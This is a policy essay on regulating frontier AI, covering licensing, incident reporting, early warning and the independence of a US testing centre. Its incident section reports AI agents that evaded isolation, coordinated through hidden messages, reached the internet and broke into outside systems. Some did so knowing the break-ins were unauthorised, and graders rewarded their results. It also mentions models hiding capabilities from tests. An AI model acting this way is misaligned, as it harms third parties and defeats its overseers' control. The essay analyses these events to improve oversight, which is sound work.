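| The test catches only 50% of dangerous models | 2.8% | 21% | Every model | Every model |
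| The test catches 99% of dangerous models | 0.06% | 34% | Flagged models | Flagged models |
| The test wrongly flags 30% of safe models | 1.5% | 12% | Every model | Flagged models |

A test that misses half of the dangerous models does more damage here than one with three times as many false alarms. This is worrying if models can recognise a test and hide what they can do. A regulator that can improve only one thing about a test should usually make it miss fewer dangerous models, at least while delaying a model does so much less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

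The company and the government may also disagree for reasons that no test can settle. Suppose the company expects to pay for only $1 billion of the $50 billion in harm, because it would go bankrupt or because nobody could prove its responsibility. If delay would certainly avert the harm, the company's threshold is 10 per cent, while the government's is still 0.2 per cent. When a model passes with a 1.2 per cent risk, the company will want to release it and the government will want to wait, even though both understand the result correctly. SAFE AI's proposal to make developers liable for unintended actions by their models would bring the two thresholds closer, but a gap would remain if the harm exceeded what the company could pay.

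A fine also has to be large enough to deter companies. The June draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the example, the company saves a hundred times that by not waiting a month.

Deciding when to end a delay is just as important. If nobody learns anything during the first month, the same calculation will justify a second month, and then a third. A stop should therefore come with a task, such as a repair followed by a new test. The first result should still count after the new test. If the company changes nothing and a flagged model passes a second, independent test, the risk falls from about 30 per cent to 8.6 per cent. Getting clearly below 2 per cent would take three passes in a row, and real tests are rarely so independent.

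The calculation stops being useful when the possible harm is enormous. If the harm is $5 trillion, the original threshold falls to 0.002 per cent, and no realistic test could clear any model. A government that applied this threshold literally would never allow another release. It would then have to include the lost benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, in the cost of delay, along with the developer's lost sales.

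### Objections to licensing and evidence from drug approval

Drug regulation in the United States offers useful evidence about licensing, because the default changed from allowing sales to forbidding them until approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly sent it back as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, in other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

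Thalidomide shows how much harm one refusal can prevent, but the 1962 drug law also had serious drawbacks. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. The law was probably not the only cause, since other countries also introduced fewer new drugs in those years. Still, delaying a useful drug harms the patients who need it, and they are harder to notice than people injured by an approved drug.

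More reviewers can reduce the harm from slow approvals. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, in return for faster decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate for the years lost to drugs that later proved unsafe was about 56,000.

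However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, an AI regulator would do better to hire enough testers than to promise every decision within 30 days.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug trial measures effects on thousands of patients, and the pill doesn't change after approval. AI has no equally trusted trial, and developers often update their models. A faulty drug also mainly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model could harm people who never used it. These differences make it harder to run a good licensing system for AI, but the last one makes it more important to have some way to stop a dangerous model.

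Another objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition. If an application costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up may give up. Suspicion is natural when a leading company asks for licences, as OpenAI did in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A high threshold would help, because small developers would need no licence until their models became as capable as the leaders'. But they would then need one just as they started to become serious rivals. The government could reduce the advantage to incumbents by charging fees in proportion to revenue and doing the testing itself, though some of it would remain.

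Officials could also misuse the power to approve models. They might hold up a company whose chatbot had criticised the president, or approve a friend's model without much testing. Drug approval gives some grounds for this fear. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy emergency contraception without a prescription. A federal judge reversed the secretary's decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated, but this took about sixteen months, by which time an AI model would be badly out of date. An AI licensing law would therefore need to require written reasons, published criteria and appeals decided within days. Such a law would be harder to abuse than the informal clearance that American companies may already face.

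Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. An American licence doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory, and Barry estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cyber ability. A one-month review would use up about a sixth of that lead, and a one-year review all of it. A government can require licences for foreign models sold at home, as the FDA does for foreign drugs, but it can't easily stop people from downloading them.

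This is a good argument against slow licensing but a weaker one against licensing itself. Part of the American lead is in models that nobody yet knows how to use safely, and a company gains little from reaching a dangerous ability first if a thief copies the weights a week later. A government could also require a license only for wide release and regulate earlier use more lightly, as the FDA does with drug research. A drug company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency objects. If AI developers had to give similar notice before their staff used a new model, the regulator could stop the few models it was worried about while most research continued.

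## How incidents are reported and investigated

A regulator can't stop a dangerous model if nobody reports the problem to it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during training and tests, and some of the victims did not hear about it for months. OpenAI and the Australian parliament have since published enough to show where the delays arose.

### Who knew what, and when

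In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it didn't intend to release. It meant many of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages in an internal service that stores software, and then to reach the internet through it. In July, agents stuck on a very hard hacking test looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran commands on dozens of its servers and took some private data.

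Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Australian ones come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
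| 19 June | An agent breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but the run continues | Some OpenAI staff |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the storage service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI's security team |
| 8–13 July | Agents rebuild their message board and break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
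| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it discloses its role | Hugging Face and the public |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody in Canberra until the next day |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | Senior Australian officials |
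| 24 September | Australia makes the breach public | Everyone |

The Australian public heard about the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it by email. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and the government announced it about five days later.

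OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Even so, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but nine days is also a long time for a government to pass on a message. A list of emergency contacts at AI companies and national cyber agencies would cost almost nothing and might have saved a week.

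Other victims also learned late that they had been targeted. OpenAI told the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, that its agents had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times (Arete News, *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N*, 2026). In response, UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later.

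### Detection and containment

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The team that saw the messages and the internet access in late May did not get its observations to the people who led the response in July. After the June alert, OpenAI let the run continue, and it took the storage service offline only when the service failed, according to CyberScoop. It then fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, without yet understanding that its agents were working together to get out. The agents were back on the internet by the next day.

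OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If it had treated the June alert this way, the run would have stopped two weeks before the break-in. A rule like this will also interrupt a lot of harmless work because of false alarms. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't see how far an incident extends may shut down far more than it needs to. Good logs show how far the incident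 extends, so the organisation can stop it quickly with less disruption.

Spot checks by people would rarely find such incidents. Anthropic found three break-ins among about 141,000 test transcripts, or about one per 47,000. At five minutes per transcript, a full-time reader would need about two years to find one. Automated searches are much faster, but they cover only the records people think to include, and Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident for that reason.

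Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a company has missed or not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

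Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, had proposed in June that a body independent of the AI companies should constantly look for such traces, starting with transcripts that users post online, unexpected network connections, and cases where an AI system's account of its work doesn't match what it did. They concede that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with much confidence. Their most promising signal, traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, would have been of little use here because the agents were running inside OpenAI.

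### Records and outside investigation

Containing an incident can destroy the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its storage service in July, it also wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI could later date the first message to 12 May, so it evidently had other records, but a company with poorer logs might have lost all record of what happened.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information for investigators, including what the agent did, which tools it had and the reasoning it wrote down. The reasoning can help show whether the agent misunderstood its limits or knowingly crossed them. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on anyway, while others refused to take part. A log of network connections alone would not have revealed this difference.

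On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page independent analysis. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in at Hugging Face but not the sighting in May, the alert in June or most of the later attack on OpenAI's own research cluster. The two groups could therefore say much more about how the agents behaved than about why OpenAI took so long to react.

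The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered the incident's wider meaning in a brief on 21 September. Loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

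Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines the company's liability. The timeline partly supports them, since acting on the June alert required no new science. But poor management alone would not explain why the agents kept looking for ways out. An investigation should examine both the company's oversight and the agents' behavior, which it can do only if the company doesn't choose the dates it covers.

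### Changes to tests and guidance

The investigation found faults in the tests. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task, ask for help or stop.

Scoring was also a problem. Forlini describes a case in which an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that graded its work marked some of the answers correct. If a grader rewards an answer without detecting the break-in, training teaches the model to break in again. OpenAI says it has improved its graders and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation.

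One company's repairs don't protect people from another company's agents. OpenAI says that of the 19 events in which agents went out of bounds in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, two involved an OpenAI model and the other 17 involved another laboratory's models. Because testers can also cause incidents, reporting rules that apply only to developers will miss some.

The American government has begun to offer guidance. NIST lists a CAISSI publication called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Training and evaluation are a sensible place to start, because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any customer used them. But CAISSI can't require a company to follow the guidance or report an incident.

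### What the law makes developers report

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require incident reports. The EU's AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's Code of Practice sets the deadlines.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
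| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
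| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

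OpenAI's incidents fit these definitions badly. Nobody died or was injured, so in California only the clause on deception might apply. That clause requires the model to have deceived its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

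Europe's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face break-in better, but OpenAI never put the model mainly responsible on the market, and the Act largely exempts research. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European rules don't cover the wiki posts either, because the posts did no measurable harm. OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, which may fill part of this gap, but only for OpenAI.

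The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they never start for a developer that doesn't look for incidents. In the Medicare breach, they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about it. After that, even a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the report would have gone only to officials in California or Brussels, because none of the three sets of rules requires developers to tell the victim. A better law would require developers to search their logs regularly and to tell the victim at the same time as the regulator.

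### Two models from aviation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony and take control of the wreckage. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, but they don't write the conclusions. The board makes recommendations but can't fine anybody or change a rule. Because it doesn't run the FAA, it can say that the FAA was at fault.

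An equivalent board for AI could have chosen its own dates for the OpenAI investigation and demanded the records from May and June. But it would have to work faster than air accident investigators do. International rules call for a preliminary report on an air accident within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. At the pace METR measured, AI models' time horizon would grow about tenfold in that year, so the preliminary report would matter most.

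The other model deals with accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes. A pilot who reports within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, as long as the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first violation in five years.

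A similar channel might have let the engineers who made the May observation report it outside OpenAI without having to prove that it was important, and other companies could have checked their own systems in June. Anonymity would be harder to protect than it is among hundreds of thousands of pilots, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a rival could often guess which one had filed a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory reports above a threshold and voluntary channels. AI probably needs both, with confidentiality only for cases that have no outside victim.

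### Candour and liability

A company that describes its mistakes in detail also helps anyone who wants to sue it. Fifteen American states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. OpenAI's lawyers may well advise it to write a vaguer report next time.

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $20 million in lawsuits and delays. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and it then pays the same $20 million plus a fine. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine exceeds $380 million. That threshold falls to $20 million if limited immunity cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million, or if the chance of discovery rises to 50 per cent without immunity. Even the lower threshold is far above the $1 million that California can fine a company for a violation.

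Immunity can encourage companies to report incidents, but so can auditors who are likely to find what a company hides. Immunity is also unfair to victims if it takes away their right to compensation. American law on air accidents offers a reasonable compromise, barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages but leaving the factual evidence available. An AI law could do the same and reduce fines for companies that report promptly, while giving no protection to those that conceal an incident or ignore a known danger.

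### An early-warning system modelled on banking

Incident reports usually concern one company. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system that would also detect risk building up across the industry, as bank supervisors have tried to do since the 2008 financial crisis. The system would cover models that developers use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The first layer gets warnings to people who can act on them. Company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and send them to expert groups on cyber, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and model theft. Each group would have plans ready, such as cutting a model off from the network or revoking its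 access. In the OpenAI case, a report in late May could have led the coordinator to warn other developers before July.

The second layer adjusts safeguards to three indicators:

- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many systems and people it can reach.
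- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for deeper access.
- The *Alignment Robustness Score* measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1.

A worse score would lead to tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits. Safeguards would also tighten across the industry if models' abilities rose unusually fast, and immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold in a test.

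The OpenAI case exposes a weakness in the formula for compute at risk. A model in a sealed test environment reaches almost nobody, so its score is close to zero. If its reach is 0.001 inside the environment and 0.5 on the internet, its score rises 500-fold, but only after it has escaped. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, but the score then depends heavily on that minimum, and there is no obvious value to choose.

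The weights for red-team hours are equally uncertain. Mehta gives an hour with full access a weight of 1 and an hour through the public interface 0.2, and calls these illustrative placeholders. If a company's own testers counted half as much as outsiders, a thousand hours of their work with full access would score 500, while a thousand hours by outsiders using the public interface would score 200. If the weight for public access were 0.6, the outsiders would score higher, at 600.

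Bank supervisors' guide for raising capital requirements starts when lending, relative to the size of the economy, is two percentage points above its long-run trend. They could check that figure against banking crises in many countries, but AI has had only one summer of well-documented incidents. Nobody can yet show that a particular score separates safe models from dangerous ones, so it would be hard to defend halting a company's work because of a model's score.

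The scores could still be used to choose which models get a closer look, because a wrong score does less harm there. Automatic responses could depend on events that need no weighting, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. A pilot could also calculate what the scores would have been before each of OpenAI's 19 published cases. If the scores would not have risen before the agents got out, the formulas need changing before anyone relies on them.

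## Staff, money and independence

Incident reports are useful to a government only if it has staff who can tell a serious warning from a trivial one. In the United States, that job would probably fall to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the centre had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. Three people led the centre between April and July 2026.

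### What a testing body needs

Building tests and checking transcripts takes skilled engineers, whom AI companies want to hire too. The body also needs specialists in subjects such as biological weapons.

Some evaluations require the model's weights. A government that stores weights becomes a target for foreign spies, so it needs very secure computers. It also needs lawyers to negotiate access and settle what it may publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan for a larger centre called CAISI+, sets aside 15 to 20 per cent of staff for legal work, purchasing and other support.

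The body's funding has to be steady, because a secure facility takes more than a year to build and few experts will leave a good job for one that may be cut in the next budget. For the same reasons, its mandate should survive a change of government.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
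| Staff | 20 to 30 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, not all working on oversight |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | A Commission decision of January 2024 and the AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse |
| Publication | At the administration's discretion | Often publishes test results | Publishes guidance, but must protect companies' confidential information |

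CAISI's $10 million is a small part of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also counts half of a $10 million loan that the centre received for 2025 and 2026. The British figure in the table is based on ABC News' estimate that CAISI gets about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. Including half the loan would raise that share to nearly a fifth, but the loan covered only the period to September 2026.

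UK AISI shows that a testing body can do good work without a statute. It built Zero Energy and published the latest results within three weeks of the test. But it depends on ministers wanting it to succeed, and a future government could close it or change its purpose without a vote in Parliament.

### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company.

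The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting head. In November Raman was still doing both jobs. It is unclear why Fall left. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) first wrote that Fall had resigned and later cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out.

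The reporting line changed too. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, at least a tenth of its staff, to the White House to work under them.

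In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts come from unnamed sources, though they agree. An informal arrangement is hard for Congress to examine because there may be no record of who gave an instruction.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

According to Transformer, the centre stopped publishing model assessments in June because of a ban. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports of an order to stop publishing findings from tests of frontier models.

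Yet CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, after the reported order, and later published findings on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST's website also lists the centre's newer guidance on incidents and its draft on uplift.

So either the order covered only American models, or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. The reports on Chinese models still include some American scores for comparison. But the public no longer gets full American government assessments of new American models, like the joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models that CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published in late 2024.

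The centre's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna cited press reports that the latest ones leave out findings on censorship and propaganda. In its own AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the centre to study these subjects and publish the results "as appropriate".

The public also knows less about the centre's access to models. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements may well have continued. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as covering tests before and after release.

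There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and companies that share models voluntarily may stop if the centre embarrasses them. Budd accepted the security concerns, but argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. One possible compromise is to publish success rates, costs and test conditions without instructions for repeating the attack, as UK AISI did in its report on Zero Energy.

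### The case for closeness to the White House

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Poor coordination is a real problem. IFP notes that CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. A testing centre with the president's attention might have solved this quickly.

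Supporters also hope that closeness will bring the centre more money. In July Kratsios told Congress that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But in November ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million, so the new arrangement had brought little or no extra money by then.

The danger is that the White House also wants American AI companies to succeed. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model a week before its launch, officials could withhold the result without falsifying it, by classifying it or asking for another month of checks.

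The centre can have influence without the White House controlling its findings. The Federation of American Scientists wants the centre's director to be able to warn the president directly and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The White House would then hear the results early but have no say in them. At present, according to press reports, some of CAISI's staff work under the people they are supposed to advise.

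### What more money would buy

IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one up to $84 million. It divides the work into four parts.

| Work | Cost a year when fully equipped | What the basic version would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and public hacking events |
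| Building tests and writing standards | $24.6 million | Anything beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Running tests and following AI progress | $13.7 million | Frequent testing across many risks, and close work with the intelligence agencies |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | Work on incident response and on protecting models from theft |

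The rest, up to $32 million, would pay for managers, support staff, overheads, outside contractors and computing. IFP assumes a full cost of about $350,000 per employee, so the four parts would pay for about 150 people, at least five times as many as CAISSI has. Computing would get about $6 million. A single test of 30,000 long runs would use most of that if each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

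IFP's estimate may be too low because it relies on a test lasting many years without a major update. But models beat Zero Energy much sooner than UK AISI had expected. If tests stop being useful that quickly, the centre can't move its engineers to other work once the first set is finished.

The Federation of American Scientists expects a larger centre to cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its plan includes a secure computing facility, with no connection to outside networks, where the government could examine a model's weights. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters, but it would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. For less sensitive tests, the centre could use the Department of Energy's computers. The centre would need 80 to 150 technical staff and take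 at least 18 months to reach full strength.

Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year, and the America First Policy Institute suggests $50 million to $100 million. The agreement between these figures counts for less because they all come from people who want a larger centre, and IFP checked its staffing against UK AISI's. Still, nobody who has published an estimate thinks $10 million is enough. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's figure for the basic version.

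IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its government budget that Britain spends on its institute. This figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

Besides Congress, money could come from NIST's existing budget or from private donors. NIST has a core research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP thinks managers could redirect roughly 70 per cent of it. Raising CAISSI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. Donations from AI companies would recreate the problem of auditors paid by the companies they audit, unless the foundation refused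 money from any company whose models CAISSI tests.

### Pay, secondments and the return to industry

In 2025 the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 and the scale for top executives at $250,600. The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000. On these figures, an engineer who spent two years in government at the top of the ordinary scale would give up about $610,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which is expensive if the shares are rising quickly.

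The government has several ways around these limits, but each solves only part of the problem:

- *Direct-hire authority* lets agencies skip most of the usual recruitment steps for AI jobs until 2028. It speeds up hiring without raising pay.
- *Bonuses* can add up to half of a salary with special approval, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. For a few critical jobs, the government's personnel office can lift that cap.
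- *Secondments* bring in staff from universities and non-profit organisations, which can share the cost. Only the Pentagon has a similar exchange programme with private companies.
- *Special government employees* can work for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs.

Part-time service would suit an evaluation institute less well than a software project, because someone could test a rival's unreleased model one month and return to their own company the next. Secondments from universities carry less risk, although some academics also consult for AI companies.

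Jobs attract people for reasons other than money. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that offers one- or two-year technical jobs, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Kratsios wants talented people to come to CAISSI for similar "tours of duty". But an evaluator who plans to join an AI company afterwards has a reason not to upset that company.

A *cooling-off period* bars former officials from working for the companies they oversaw. If a one-year ban kept the engineer above out of work, the total cost of two years' service would rise to about $1.1 million, and many good candidates would refuse the job. The government could pay former officials their salaries during the ban. If CAISSI had 30 employees on two-year tours, 15 would leave each year, and paying each of them $195,200 would cost about $2.9 million, more than a quarter of its current allocation.

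A cheaper rule would let people return to industry at once but bar them from dealing with the centre for a year. Evaluators could also stay out of any test of a former employer's models. That seems better than refusing to hire people from the leading companies, who are among the few with experience building frontier models.

### Protecting independence by law

A statute protects a body's existence and purpose, because a minister can't abolish the body without the legislature. It also makes the body harder to adapt. A law that listed today's dangerous AI abilities would soon be out of date, so it is better for the law to define the job broadly and let the body update the details.

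Fixed terms are supposed to let a director deliver bad news without being fired for it. They also make it harder to replace someone who does the job badly. In the United States they may not offer much protection. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Congress might have more freedom to protect the head of a purely advisory centre, but a court would probably have to decide.

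Protected funding lets a body plan for several years and makes it harder to punish for an unwelcome report, but it also gives elected representatives less control if the body wastes money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. Even so, its acting head declined to draw the next instalment in February 2025, and later that year Congress cut the maximum it can draw by almost half. A compromise for an AI body would be a five-year budget with a review partway through. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a review by Congress's auditors after three years.

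A duty to publish might have helped most in CAISI's case. A law could require a summary of every completed assessment within, say, 60 days, and let officials withhold dangerous details if they say they have done so. Congress could see the full version. Publishing would take staff time, and some companies might share less. Officials could still avoid a subject by never finishing the assessment, so the centre should also publish a list of the tests it has started.

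### The bill to put CAISSI in statute

Obernolte has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would make these changes:

| | Now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Commerce Department can reorganise or close the centre | The law requires a centre within NIST, but expires after five years |
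| Director | No fixed term | The commerce secretary appoints a qualified director, still with no fixed term |
| Money | $10 million a year | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress votes for it in each budget |
| Pay | Federal limits, with some exceptions | Up to 15 experts can earn as much as the vice president |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | The administration decides | The centre must publish its standards and guidance, but may keep its assessments private |
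| White House | Informal reporting | The director joins discussions of AI policy and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council |

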